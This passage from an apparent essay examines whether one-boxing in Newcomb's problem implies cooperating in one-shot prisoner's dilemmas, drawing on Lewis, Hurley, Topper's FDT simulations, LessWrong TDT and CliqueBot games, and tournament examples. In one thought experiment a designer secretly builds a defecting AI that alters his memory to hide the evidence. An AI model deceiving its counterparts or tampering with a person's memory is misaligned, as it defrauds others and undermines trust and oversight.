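A predictor can also have a much more informative record than a fellow player. In one of Leslie's stories, a man has faced Newcomb's problem twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time, a message in the opaque box showed that a Professor Laplace had predicted his choice correctly. The man made both choices many times, so he has direct evidence that the predictions match his choices. Alice has no comparable evidence about a stranger she will meet once, and has to infer the correlation between their choices from how similar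 they seem. She should therefore usually be less sure of it.

Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, finds a more basic difference. Newcomb's problem, as people usually tell it, is the last of a long series of predictions, while Lewis's dilemma is a single game. Lewis thought his argument applied to the dilemmas of ordinary life, but Woodward replies that these mostly repeat. Countries set trade barriers year after year, and a company repeatedly sets its prices against the same competitor. He thinks it would be a mistake to defect in such cases just because defecting is the dominant choice in a single game.

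Woodward also argues that if Newcomb's problem repeats and the predictor is a little better than chance, a player does better by always leaving the thousand. With 60% accuracy, a player who leaves it in each of 100 games can expect about $60 million, and one who takes it each time can expect about $40.1 million. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, accepts Lewis's comparison but concludes that a player should take one box if the game repeats indefinitely and both if it happens once. He thinks both answers have seemed plausible because Nozick's description doesn't specify which game the player is in.

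When the game is repeated, even a causal decision theorist has a reason to cooperate, because doing so can affect later rounds. They have the same reason to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem if the predictor learns from past choices. In a single game, this reason disappears and the original disagreement remains. Repetition therefore limits what Lewis's argument implies about everyday life, but it doesn't show that a one-boxer may defect in a single many-player game.

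### What the players can do as a group

Susan Hurley argued in 1991 that people who find cooperation attractive are not responding to evidence. Evidential reasoning, she noted, has the same form in many problems but is much more appealing in some than in others. Few people would advise the son in Nozick's example to give up an academic career to get better news about his genes. Hurley's explanation was that the prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma can together cause outcomes they could agree on, while the son has no partner with whom he could change the genes he inherited.

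Players in Lewis's game do have this power. If Alice and Sue both leave their thousands, each causes the other to receive a million. But in Newcomb's problem, a player who leaves the thousand doesn't cause anyone to receive anything. Hurley thought that people who one-box assume, naturally but without justification, that they have a similar power. Her explanation fits Shafir and Tversky's finding that most players declined the smaller prize when a computer program had predicted their choices, but other explanations fit it too.

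The payoff rule determines which groups have this power. Under the proportional rule with 101 players, any two who leave their thousands give each other $10,000, so each is $9,000 better off than if both had taken the thousand, whatever the other 99 do. Under the all-others rule, two players can do nothing for each other if anyone else takes the thousand. Only the whole group can guarantee its members the million.

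Someone who follows Hurley can leave the thousand when playing with Sue and take it when facing a predictor, a combination that Lewis considered inconsistent. The difference Hurley identifies therefore bears on what is rational. It gives a reason to cooperate that a two-boxer could accept, so cooperating does not commit someone to one-boxing. But a one-boxer who acts on evidence still has reason to cooperate with Sue, because the evidential reason for one-boxing applies there too.

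Alice and Sue can bring about the better outcome together, but Alice cannot do it alone, and whatever Sue does, Alice still gets $1,000 more by taking the $1,000. To cooperate, she has to reason about what the two of them should do together and then do her part, as in the team reasoning that Gold and Colman describe. A causal decision theorist who evaluates only individual acts will not reason this way. Even a player who does needs some reason to expect that Sue will too, and without communication she cannot get Sue's agreement. Sue's similarity to her can supply that reason, and she does not need to treat her own choice as evidence.

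### What the other party has at stake

Bermúdez later argues that the prisoner's dilemma is a strategic choice, in which each player has to consider what the other wants and expects, while Newcomb's problem is a parametric choice, in which the player faces a fixed environment. He doesn't count the predictor as a player because it practically knows what the player will do, does not really choose, and has no preferences over the outcomes.

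Badici answers each of these. Even a very reliable forecast may fall short of knowledge. The predictor could have made a different forecast, and the player's act does not cause the forecast. And anyone playing a prediction game presumably prefers to be right. Woodward thinks the most we can infer is that the predictor wants the player to get something but not everything. Such a predictor would dislike the outcomes $0 and $1,001,000, which are the payoffs when the forecast is wrong. Badici and Woodward therefore agree on what the predictor prefers, although Woodward doesn't count this as a ranking that would make the predictor an egoist.

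The table compares a predictor who wants only to be right with Sue, who wants only money.

| | Result for the predictor | Result for Sue |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice leaves the thousand, and the other party matches** | Right | $1,000,000 |
| **Alice leaves it, and the other party doesn't match** | Wrong | $1,001,000 |
| **Alice takes it, and the other party matches** | Right | $1,000 |
| **Alice takes it, and the other party doesn't match** | Wrong | $0 |

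Sue gets her best outcome only if the predictor is wrong, which is why only some Newcomb problems can be prisoner's dilemmas. Both prisoners prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but a predictor who cares only about being right has no preference between correctly predicting one box and correctly predicting two. Sobel describes versions in which the predictor prefers correctly predicting one. Taking two boxes and predicting two is then an equilibrium, but both the player and the predictor would prefer taking one and predicting one. He suggests that these versions may leave room for cooperative reasoning, since both could gain from it.

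Sue's interest in the money also gives her a motive to mislead Alice, which an honest predictor lacks. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, raised this difference as an objection to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which draws conclusions about cooperation from Newcomb's problem. A predictor gains nothing if Alice overestimates its accuracy, but Sue gains if Alice wrongly believes that their choices are correlated. Sue therefore has a reason to seem more like Alice than she is, and to look for a way to defect that Alice won't have thought of.

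A motive to deceive lowers the correlation Alice should expect between her choice and Sue's, but whether it lowers it enough to matter depends on the payoffs. Suppose a sincere partner would match Alice's choice 75% of the time, and an insincere one would always defect. In Lewis's game, Alice should still cooperate under EDT if there is more than a 1 in 500 chance that Sue is sincere. With the payoffs of Hofstadter's letter game, that chance would have to be more than 80%.

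Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives differ and that this may complicate the dilemma. But he suggested treating the decision to look for a way to defect as a defection, or as a chance of one. If Alice starts looking for a way to defect, she has evidence that Sue is looking too. The choice that links them would then come earlier, when each decides whether to look. This reply works only if the two are alike at that stage, and Sue may reason like Alice but be more willing to deceive.

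Different interests create another problem, which stronger correlation cannot solve. In Newcomb's problem, Alice's act and an accurate model of her decision procedure can both serve Alice's preferences, so she can look for the policy that best satisfies them. In the dilemma, Alice and Sue have opposite preferences between the two outcomes in which only one of them cooperates. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* uses this distinction to separate problems that updateless decision theory can handle from problems that need a theory of games. Players who share one set of preferences can each carry out their part of the best joint plan, but players who don't may first have to settle how much weight to give each player's preferences.

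In the simplest boxes games, players don't have to choose among cooperative outcomes because of symmetry. But games like Oesterheld's exchange of cakes have several such outcomes, each favouring a different player, so a player who accepts the whole argument for one-boxing may still not know what to do. Even perfectly correlated players need a way to choose among these outcomes, so the other players' stakes affect what is rational in these games.

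### Two designers and hidden code

Wei Dai constructed a case in which one-boxing and cooperating seem entirely separable. Two people each design an AI, and each wants her own AI to get the highest total score. The AIs first face some problems alone, including Newcomb's, and then play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other. Neither AI can see the other's code, so they can't use the conditional programs that make cooperation an ordinary equilibrium.

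Suppose the first problem is Newcomb's, with an accurate predictor who studies each AI, and the second is Lewis's game. In Newcomb's problem, the designer's choice comes before the prediction and causes it, so even a causal decision theorist should build an AI that one-boxes. In Lewis's game, she cannot affect the other AI, and her own AI gets $1,000 more by taking the thousand. By causal reasoning, her best design leaves the thousand in Newcomb's problem and takes it in Lewis's game.

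Wei Dai argued that an AI could behave this way without a special exception, by following the rule of doing what its creator would have wanted it to do when she wrote it. An AI that began with causal decision theory and could rewrite itself would arrive at much the same design. It would gain by becoming a one-boxer, because later predictors would see that it was one, but it would gain nothing by becoming a cooperator if no other player could check that it had.

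Yudkowsky replied that this argument assumes the designers' choices are independent and then applies the same reasoning to both. If each designer can work out that "the smart thing to do" is to build a defector, and predict that the other will do the same, their choices are not independent. In his view, anyone who predicts that the other AI will defect is already guessing what its code does. He imagined an observer watching AIs from different planets deal with one another. If the first three dealings all ended in mutual cooperation, the observer would expect the same of the fourth, even though the AIs had never influenced one another.

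He also denied that timeless decision theory, his precursor to functional decision theory, requires an AI to cooperate with every stranger. An AI that follows the theory cooperates only if doing so raises the chance that the other will cooperate by enough, given the payoffs. If the two designers really think independently, the AI will defect without being specially instructed to.

Wei Dai answered that designers can reach similar conclusions in different ways. Some find cooperation obvious and will build cooperators, some find defection obvious and will build defectors, and a third group has no firm intuition and tries to reason the matter out. The choice of a designer in this third group is evidence mainly about what the rest of the group will choose. With payoffs of 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 6 and 0 if only one defects, she should build a cooperator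 only if more than 20% of all designers are undecided and will reach her conclusion. In Lewis's game, the threshold is 0.1%.

He also imagined a designer who pretends to agree with Yudkowsky, secretly builds an AI that defects, and has it alter his memory to remove the evidence. This designer would beat every cooperator he met. Yudkowsky answered that the trick works only while it is rare and hard to predict, because cooperators who expect enough such designers will defect. When Wei Dai recast the case as a brain lesion that makes someone defect without meaning to, another participant replied that this person is merely lucky. Nobody could deliberately copy his luck, because deciding to acquire the lesion would already be deciding to defect.

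With the code hidden, an evidential one-boxer therefore still has to ask how many of the others will decide as she does. A causal designer no longer has any reason to build a cooperator, but she still has her reason to build a one-boxer, so building a one-boxer for causal reasons doesn't commit her to building a cooperator.

In a later example, Wei Dai removed the correlation between designers. A host has already built two AIs that follow timeless decision theory and cannot change themselves. A person submits a third, and the host's AIs read its code. Two of the three then play a dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 1, 6 and 0, without knowing which opponent they face. If the third AI always defects, each of the host's AIs is equally likely to face the other or the defector. Its expected payoff is 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. The defector therefore gets 6 whenever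 it plays, while a cooperator in its place would get 5.

Even a designer who follows timeless decision theory should therefore submit the defector. Yudkowsky asked whether the host's AIs might defect against everyone if they saw a defector among the three, to discourage people from submitting one. This would lower the payoff of each of the host's AIs by 1.5 on average, but if the designer foresaw it, she would submit a cooperator and all three would get 5. He also asked why there would be two cooperators if submitting a defector is always the sensible choice. The example just assumes they are there. The designer has no counterpart whose choice is correlated with hers, so a one-boxer can submit a defector here without giving up her reason for one-boxing.

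## Does cooperation dominate?

Some defenders of acausal cooperation say that their way of deciding dominates the alternatives, even though Wei Dai's defector gets more than the cooperators it plays against. Whether the claim is true depends on whether "dominates" refers to acts, outcomes, expected payoffs or whole ways of making decisions.

### Acts, outcomes and expected payoffs

As a claim about acts, it is false by definition, because defecting strictly dominates cooperating in any prisoner's dilemma, however alike the players are.

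A player can change this by relabelling the columns of the table. Suppose Alice uses the columns "Sue does the same as me" and "Sue does the opposite". In Lewis's game, leaving the thousand is $999,000 better for Alice if Sue does the same and $1,001,000 worse if Sue does the opposite, so neither act dominates. If Alice is certain that Sue will do the same, only the first column is left, and leaving the thousand dominates. But this is just the symmetry argument in another form. A causal decision theorist will object that Alice's own act helps to determine which column is true, and insist on columns that describe only what Sue does.

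The claim that cooperation dominates is more defensible when it is about outcomes. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Universal cooperation Pareto-dominates universal defection under all the payoff rules, but it doesn't Pareto-dominate every other outcome. Under the proportional rule, for example, a lone taker gets $1,001,000 and would be worse off if she cooperated.

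Universal cooperation is itself dominated when the organiser counts a majority, because nearly half the players could take the thousand without emptying any boxes. In some two-player dilemmas, both players can also do better by randomising than by always cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a dilemma "pure" if this is impossible. A symmetric game is pure if R is at least the average of T and S. Lewis's game is pure, because R is $1,000,000 and the average is $500,500.

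The claim about expected payoffs is true only when the correlation gap exceeds the game's threshold, which is 0.001 in Lewis's game and a third in Hofstadter's letter game. A defender of acausal cooperation can accept this condition and still make the bolder claim that a player who cooperates when the gap exceeds the threshold, and defects otherwise, will do at least as well as any rival in every group of players.

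### The strategies to beat

In *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, Yudkowsky (2016) sets out the argument that logical decision theories handle every fair problem that causal decision theory handles, and others too, so an agent loses nothing by switching to one of them. He then discusses an example that seems to refute this argument.

A player who chooses as if she were alone could take the thousand in every game, as Lewis did, or she could leave it when a predictor fills the box and take it when other players fill the box. Neal's reason for one-boxing leads to the second strategy if the predictor works by simulation, and so does the causal reasoning of Wei Dai's two designers.

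Both strategies always defect in games with other players. They differ only in Newcomb's problem, where the first two-boxes and the second one-boxes. One-boxing earns far more on average if the predictor is reliable, so acausal cooperation can beat the first strategy just by one-boxing. To beat the second, it has to do better in the games with other players.

### When two players can recognise each other

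*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) used evolutionary simulations to compare agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT) with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The defectors represented CDT agents, who always defect in a one-shot dilemma. Agents met in random pairs and played a game in which two cooperators got 7 each, two defectors got 4 each, and a lone defector got 10 while the cooperator got 1. Before choosing, each agent saw a signal of the other's type, which was right 90% of the time.

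An FDT agent cooperated if the signal indicated that the other was also an FDT agent, and otherwise defected. With equal numbers of the three types, FDT agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. Topper then let a population of 10,000 evolve, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. The FDT agents took over. When defectors began with a large majority, the FDT agents still took over if there were occasional random mutations, but without mutations the defectors kept their lead of about 9 to 1.

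Topper concludes that FDT dominates CDT in this game and can never do worse, because FDT agents cooperate only when they expect to gain by it. This reasoning compares an FDT agent's two options as FDT evaluates them, so it doesn't show that an FDT agent will do at least as well as a defector in the same game.

The result depends on how accurate the signals are. When the signals were right only 60% of the time, the FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. With no signals, FDT agents would never do better than defectors. If a fraction f of the population are FDT agents who cooperate and the rest are defectors, the FDT agents average 1 + 6f and the defectors average 4 + 6f, which is 3 more. FDT agents prefer cooperating to universal defection, which gives everyone 4, as long as f is more than one half. So defectors would spread until only half the population were FDT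 agents, and then everyone would defect.

Whether cooperation dominates also depends on which rivals are in the population. A defector that gave off the same signals as an FDT agent would get 10 from an FDT agent it fooled, while a real FDT agent would get 7. Topper describes FDT as invulnerable to invasion, but the simulations of this game included no such impostors.

### The three-player game

With three players, even perfect recognition is not enough. A game posted on LessWrong in August 2011 shows this for agents that follow timeless decision theory (TDT), the precursor of FDT. A simulation repeatedly picks three agents at random, shows each the others' source code and has each privately choose to cooperate or defect. An agent that cooperates gives 3 children to each of the other two and none to itself. An agent that defects gives itself 2 children. The three agents then leave the simulation,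 and their children, which decide the same way their parents do, join it. Each agent wants as many children of its own as possible and doesn't care about later generations or other agents of its kind.

An agent that cooperates has 0, 3 or 6 children, depending on whether none, one or both of the other two cooperate, and one that defects has 2, 5 or 8. Defecting therefore gives an agent 2 more children whatever the other two do. But if all three cooperate, each has 6 children, compared with only 2 if all three defect.

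Suppose the population consists of TDT agents and unconditional defectors. All the TDT agents in a trio make the same choice, so each can compare what happens if they all cooperate with what happens if they all defect. The game's author works through the three cases in *decision theory paradox answer key*:

- If both of the others are defectors, a TDT agent has no children by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it defects.
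- If one of the others is a TDT agent, it has 3 children by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it cooperates.
- If both of the others are TDT agents, it has 6 children by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it cooperates.

A defector in a trio with two TDT agents gets 3 children from each of them and 2 from itself. Its total of 8 is more than the 6 that each member of a trio of cooperators gets. So if a single defector enters a population of TDT agents, defectors will spread.

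This can't happen with two players who read each other's code, because a TDT agent that refuses to help a defector harms nobody else. With three players, a TDT agent can't help the other TDT agent without also helping the defector.

### Where the population settles

The defectors don't take over completely, since they do well only when they meet two TDT agents. Let b be the number of children that a cooperator gives to each of the others, let d be the number that a defector gives itself, and let s be the share of TDT agents in a very large population. On average, a TDT agent has

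s² × 2b + 2s(1 − s) × b + (1 − s)² × d

children. The three terms cover the cases where it meets two, one and no other TDT agents. A defector always has its own d children, and gets another 2b if it meets two TDT agents, so its average is

d + s² × 2b.

The two averages are equal when 2b(1 − s) = d(2 − s), which gives

s = 2(b − d)/(2b − d).

If the share of TDT agents is below this level, they have more children than the defectors, so their share rises. If it is above, they have fewer and their share falls. The population therefore settles at this level, which is one half when b is 3 and d is 2. The answer key gets the same result from a differential equation, which it describes as a heuristic calculation rather than a rigorous proof.

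When half the population are TDT agents, both kinds of agent have 3.5 children on average, compared with 6 in a population of only TDT agents. The TDT agents therefore reproduce at about 58% of the rate they would without the defectors. The original post put the figure at less than 30%, probably because it compared totals per trio instead of children per agent. In the answer key, an average trio in the evenly mixed population adds 5.25 TDT agents and a trio of TDT agents adds 18, which gives a ratio of 29%. But an average trio in the mixed population contains only 1.5 TDT agents, so each TDT agent has an average of 3.5 children.

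Other payoffs can be much worse for the cooperators. If b is 201 and d is 200, TDT agents make up only 1/101 of the population, and everyone has about 200 children instead of the 402 they would have if everyone cooperated. TDT agents do far better in the boxes games. The three-player game with the proportional rule has the same structure, with b equal to $500,000 and d equal to $1,000. If agents reproduced in proportion to their winnings, TDT agents would settle at about 99.9% of the population.

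The formula holds only when b is greater than d. Suppose b is still 3, but defecting is worth 4 instead of 2. The game is still a dilemma, because three cooperators have 6 children each and three defectors have 4. But a TDT agent with only one other TDT agent in its trio now has 3 children by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so it defects. TDT agents therefore cooperate only when all three players are TDT agents, so defectors get nothing from them and gradually die out. This happens only once the reward for defecting is above 3, and raising it from 2 to almost 3 makes cooperators rarer.

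The all-others rule also protects TDT agents in this way. With three players, if one takes the thousand, the other two find their boxes empty, so a TDT agent leaves its thousand only if both other players are TDT agents too.

### Free-riding and exploitation

The defector in a mixed trio free-rides, gaining a lot from the two cooperators without cooperating itself. The cooperators gain too, since each has 3 children and would have had 2 if all three had defected.

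A defector exploits a cooperator if the cooperator ends up worse off than if it and everyone whose choice is tied to its own had defected. In the three-player game, a TDT agent that mistook two defectors for its own kind and cooperated would have no children, instead of the 2 it would have had by defecting. The TDT agents in this game avoid that mistake by reading each other's code.

The same act can be free-riding under one payoff rule and exploitation under another. Suppose that in a game with 101 players, 100 with tied choices leave the thousand and one takes it. The player who takes it free-rides on the others under the proportional rule, but exploits them under the all-others rule because their boxes are empty. The proportional rule protects even small groups from exploitation, since if only two players with tied choices leave the thousand, each still gets at least $10,000.

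These definitions differ from those in Pettit's *Free Riding and Foul Dealing* (1986). Pettit thought that foul dealing, or benefiting oneself by hurting others, happens only when everyone's cooperation is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample, a variation on its job applicants example. If there are two jobs instead of one, a single liar leaves the others with a chance, but is still a foul dealer. The Encyclopedia suggests that defection is foul dealing whenever it makes the cooperators worse off than they were before.

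By that test, the defector in the three-player game is a foul dealer, because each cooperator has 3 children instead of 6. This may be the right standard for blaming the defector, but it doesn't show that the cooperators made a mistake. They couldn't make the defector cooperate, so they could only choose between having 3 children each and having 2.

Barasz and colleagues use a stricter test, under which a program is unexploitable only if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. If this test were extended to three players, the TDT agents would not be allowed to cooperate in a mixed trio, and each would lose one child as a result.

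### Why CliqueBots win

In the 2011 game, another competitor, a three-player CliqueBot, does better than both TDT agents and defectors. It cooperates only if both other players are exact copies of itself. TDT agents treat it as a defector, because nothing they do will make it cooperate with them. The table shows how many children each kind of agent has with different partners.

| Other two players | TDT agent | Defector | CliqueBot |
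|---|---|---|---|
| **Two TDT agents** | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| **One TDT agent and one other** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Two CliqueBots** | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Two defectors, or a defector and a CliqueBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In this population, CliqueBot dominates unconditional defection. It does better when its partners are two CliqueBots, because all three cooperate, and just as well with every other pair. Like a defector, it free-rides on TDT agents. TDT agents don't dominate defectors, because a defector that meets two TDT agents has more children than a TDT agent that does.

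If s is the share of TDT agents and k is the share of CliqueBots, the average numbers of children are:

- 2 + 6s² for a defector
- 2 + 6s² + 4k² for a CliqueBot
- 2 + 2s + 2s² for a TDT agent

CliqueBots therefore always reproduce faster than defectors. TDT agents can reproduce faster than both for a while. If they are a quarter of the population and almost all the rest are defectors, they average about 2.6 children and the others about 2.4. But they lose this lead as their share approaches one half. Once the defectors are gone, CliqueBots reproduce faster than TDT agents whatever the share of each, and in the long run almost the whole population is CliqueBots.

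TDT agents fall behind because of the mixed trio, where two of them cooperate in the presence of a defector. The two have 6 children between them, and the defector has 8. If they both defected, they would have 4 between them, and the defector would have 2. Cooperating therefore gives each TDT agent one more child but gives the defector six more. CliqueBots never cooperate when a defector is present.

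### What the agents were trying to do

*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011), by the game's author, offers a solution to the puzzle. The TDT agents cared only about their immediate children, and they did well by that standard. They did badly in the contest because it judged them by the size of their population many generations later. If the prize were something each agent enjoyed, instead of children who go on to play, there would be no paradox, because the agents' short-term choices would also be best for them in the long run.

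If TDT agents cared about distant descendants, they would usually cooperate only when both of the others were TDT agents. In an evenly mixed population of TDT agents and defectors, this would lower their average from 3.5 children to 3, but lower the defectors' from 3.5 to 2. The TDT agents would then take over and eventually have almost 6 children each. Refusing to help the defector would be less attractive if the agents expected the game to end soon or cared much less about later generations.

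In a discussion of the answer key, Douglas Knight raised a more basic problem that applies even to agents who care only about their own children. An agent may wait a long time for its turn, and the choices of TDT agents who play earlier will affect which partners it is likely to meet. Since all TDT agents follow the same policy, an agent that expects a late turn should compare having about 3.5 children if the policy is to help one fellow TDT agent with having almost 6 if the policy is to refuse. The author agreed that the simple calculation was incomplete. The best policy therefore depends on the starting population and on when the agent expects to play, and it is not clear that the TDT agents should ever have let the defectors free-ride.

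Another participant in that discussion pointed out that having many descendants differs from having a large share of the population. In this game, both aims favour refusing to help a defector, but in other games an agent might have to give up some descendants to keep its share from falling.

These replies defend TDT as a way to pursue a given aim. They are less helpful to someone who argues, as Topper does, that evolution shows which way of deciding is best. Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, including a simple instruction to defect that has no aim behind it.

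### No strategy wins in every population

CliqueBot's success also depends on the other programs in the population. Two kinds of CliqueBot, A and B, written differently, are enough to prove that no strategy wins in every population.

1. In a population made up almost entirely of A, any agent that is not a copy of A nearly always meets two As. Both defect against it, so it has at most 2 children, while the As have 6 each.
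2. In a population made up almost entirely of B, the same is true of any agent that is not a copy of B.
3. No program is an exact copy of both A and B.
4. So every program, including A and B themselves, loses in at least one of these populations.

If a population contains only A and B, whichever starts with more members will take over. An A has 2 + 4a² children on average, where a is A's share of the population, and a B has 2 + 4b², where b is B's share. The same happens when far-sighted TDT agents meet CliqueBots, since each kind then cooperates only with its own. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* calls this at least a fair fight.

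CliqueBots can do very badly in a more varied population. In that post's words, they "declare war on every other decision theory", while TDT agents can also cooperate with other conditional cooperators. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of program. Nine of them recognise one another and cooperate in any trio made up only of those nine kinds, and the tenth is CliqueBot. A program of any of the nine kinds has 5.24 children on average, and a CliqueBot has 2.04.

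The two-clique proof relies on opponents that respond to a program's text, which may seem arbitrary. But Barasz and colleagues found a similar obstacle among programs that, like FairBot, respond only to what they can prove about each other's behaviour. If two such programs act differently towards a third, some program of this type will cooperate with one of them and defect against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector. In Lewis's game, FairBot gets $1,000 against TrollBot, and an unconditional cooperator gets $1,000,000.

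Mutual cooperation can fail even when the opponent is not perverse. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of conditional cooperators that need more and more steps of reasoning before they cooperate. Any program of FairBot's type that defects against unconditional defectors will reach mutual cooperation with at most a limited number of these conditional cooperators.

There are even opponents against which no program is best. For example, an opponent might pick a whole number at random, with larger numbers less likely, and cooperate if the other program's text contains a larger number. Whatever number a programmer includes, a larger one would be slightly more likely to secure cooperation.

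No strategy wins everywhere, so failing to do so isn't a particular fault of acausal cooperation. A useful comparison has to specify which opponents a player is likely to meet and what they can find out about her. Players in the boxes games usually can't read each other's code, which gives a defector an advantage that it didn't have in Topper's simulations.

### Ninety-nine cooperators and one defector

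Wei Dai proposed the example in Yudkowsky's article, a tournament in which the agents can't read one another's code. Ninety-nine agents who follow a logical decision theory (LDT) and one CDT agent each play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against every other agent. The LDT agents can't tell which opponent is the CDT agent, so they have to treat everyone alike. If they defected, they would be defecting against one another, so they all cooperate, while the CDT agent defects every time.

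With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the totals are as follows.

| | Each LDT agent | The CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| **LDT agents cooperate** | 196 | 297 |
| **LDT agents defect** | 99 | 99 |

The CDT agent wins the tournament by a wide margin. But in a comment on the article, Jaime Sevilla Molina questioned whether the LDT agents are losing, since they get about twice as much by cooperating as they would by defecting. In other words, the CDT agent free-rides on them but doesn't exploit them. They would still have reason to cooperate if up to 49 of the 100 agents defected. In a tournament of Lewis's game, even two LDT agents among 98 defectors would do better by cooperating, because each would get $1,000,000 from the other and give up only $99,000.

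Yudkowsky gives two replies on behalf of LDT. The first adds an agent called LDT-Prime, whose algorithm differs just enough from the others' that it doesn't see its choices as tied to theirs. LDT-Prime also defects and gets as much as the CDT agent, but it still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. So the advantage in the tournament comes from being unlike the majority, and an agent can have it without using causal decision theory.

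This is a good defence of logical decision theories as a family, but it also introduces a rival that the 99 LDT agents don't dominate. In this tournament, LDT-Prime behaves like a player who leaves the thousand when facing a predictor and takes it when facing anyone else. It gets the predictor's million and also free-rides on the cooperators. Its advantage lasts only while it is rare. If most of the agents were LDT-Primes, their choices would be tied to one another's, and they would cooperate for the same reason the LDT agents do.

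The second reply is that the tournament is unfair because the LDT agent has 98 opponents who will do whatever it does, and the CDT agent has none. Letting the two take turns against the same 98 LDT agents doesn't remove this difference. The LDT agent gets 196 and the CDT agent gets 294, but only the LDT agent's defection would make the other 98 defect, in the sense that matters to LDT.

To explain what he means by unfair, Yudkowsky imagines a $20 bill lying in the street. Two days earlier, the predictor Omega bombed an orphanage if it predicted that the LDT algorithm would choose to pick up the bill. An LDT agent leaves the bill, and a CDT agent takes it. The CDT agent thinks the test was fair, because Omega has already gone and anyone could have picked up the same $20. The LDT agent thinks it was unfair, because the same act had a terrible consequence for one algorithm and none for the other.

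Yudkowsky nevertheless accepts that the $20 example seems to refute the general claim, at least technically. CDT agents end up richer in some problems that look fair by CDT's standard, so LDT agents don't do well in every problem where CDT agents do. He adds that the tournament seems like a fairly natural example.

The complaint about fairness is also awkward for LDT's defenders, because it resembles the causal decision theorists' complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the usual answer from FDT's supporters, which is that we should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent, and one-boxers do better. By the same test, the CDT agent's behaviour is the more rational in the tournament. LDT's defenders can reply that an LDT agent would get only 99 by defecting, so it made the best choice open to it.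 But a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say something similar, since taking only that box would have left her $1,000 worse off.

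## When cooperation carries less risk

A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty still has $1,000. A player who leaves the thousand can end up with nothing, whether a predictor or other players fill her box. How much danger she is in depends on the payoff rule and on why the others' choices tend to match hers. The same game can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another, so it helps to separate four risks:

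- the spread of her payoff, which statisticians measure by its standard deviation, roughly its typical distance from the average
- the chance of ending up with nothing
- the cost of being wrong about the correlation, which is what she loses by cooperating if her choice is no evidence about the others' choices
- exploitation by impostors, who seem to reason as she does but defect

### One predictor or a hundred players

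Suppose Alice leaves the thousand in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is 99% reliable. She gets the million 99% of the time and nothing otherwise. Her average payoff is $990,000, with a standard deviation of about $99,500.

Suppose Alice plays with 100 other people, each of whom has a 99% chance of leaving the thousand if she does, and their errors are independent. Under the proportional rule, each of them who leaves it adds $10,000 to her box, so her average is again $990,000, but each error now costs her only $10,000. Splitting the million into N independent contributions divides the standard deviation by √N, so with 100 others it is a tenth as large, about $9,950. Alice has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of getting less than $950,000, and she gets nothing only if all 100 err. Investors reduce their risk in the same way by spreading their money over many companies.

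If the organiser counts a majority, Alice's box is full as long as at least 50 of the others leave the thousand. It would take 51 errors to empty the box, which is so unlikely that she can ignore the risk. Under the all-others rule, one error is enough to empty it. The chance that nobody errs is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so she has about a 63% chance of getting nothing.

| What fills Alice's box | Average payoff | Standard deviation | Chance of nothing, independent errors | Chance of nothing, shared errors |
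|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One predictor** | $990,000 | $99,500 | 1% | 1% |
| **Proportional rule** | $990,000 | $9,950 | Almost 0 | 1% |
| **Majority, counted** | $1,000,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1% |
| **All-others rule** | $366,000 | $481,700 | 63% | 1% |

Alice can still have a good reason to leave the thousand under the all-others rule. If she takes it, the others will almost certainly not all leave theirs, so she can expect only $1,000. Ordinary caution about money makes little difference. Suppose every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, so a second million matters much less than the first. Under EDT, she should still leave the thousand if she starts with more than about $20.

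### When the others err together

In the last column of the table, the 100 others always choose alike and fail to match Alice 1% of the time. All three rules then give her the same prospects as a single predictor. The proportional and majority rules lose their advantages, but under the all-others rule, shared errors are much safer than independent ones.

Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. If the errors of any two players have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation under the proportional rule with N others is

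$99,500 × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ).

With 100 other players and a ρ of 0.1, this is about $33,000. Adding more players hardly lowers it, because even with billions it would be about $31,500.

Alice has reason to expect shared errors. The others match her only because they reason in similar ways, so an argument for defecting that persuades one of them may persuade many. Uncertainty about how similar they are also makes their errors more likely to occur together. Suppose there is a 98% chance that all the others will match her perfectly and a 2% chance that they will all toss coins. Each of them still has a 99% chance of matching her. But under the proportional rule, the standard deviation of her payout is about $70,000, because she loses about half the million if they toss coins. If the organiser counts a majority, she has about a 0.9% chance of getting nothing, almost the same as with the predictor.

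### If there is no correlation

If Alice's choice is no evidence about anyone else's, leaving the thousand costs her exactly $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, in Lewis's game, and under the proportional and all-others rules. If her box is empty, it would have been empty anyway. If the others are certain to match her, she gains $999,000 by leaving the thousand. Leaving it therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance of a complete correlation is above 1 in 1,000. One commenter on *newcomb's altruism* left the thousand for much the same reason, writing that being a freeloader is "barely a benefit" when the prizes are so unequal.

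The same mistake is expensive in Hofstadter's letter game. If a player's choice is no evidence of what the others will do, cooperating loses her $1 for each opponent who defects and $2 for each who cooperates, a total of between $19 and $38. If the others all choose as she does, cooperating gains her $38. The simpler game that Oesterheld uses is between these extremes. A player always gets $5 more by defecting, but everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and only $5 if all defect.

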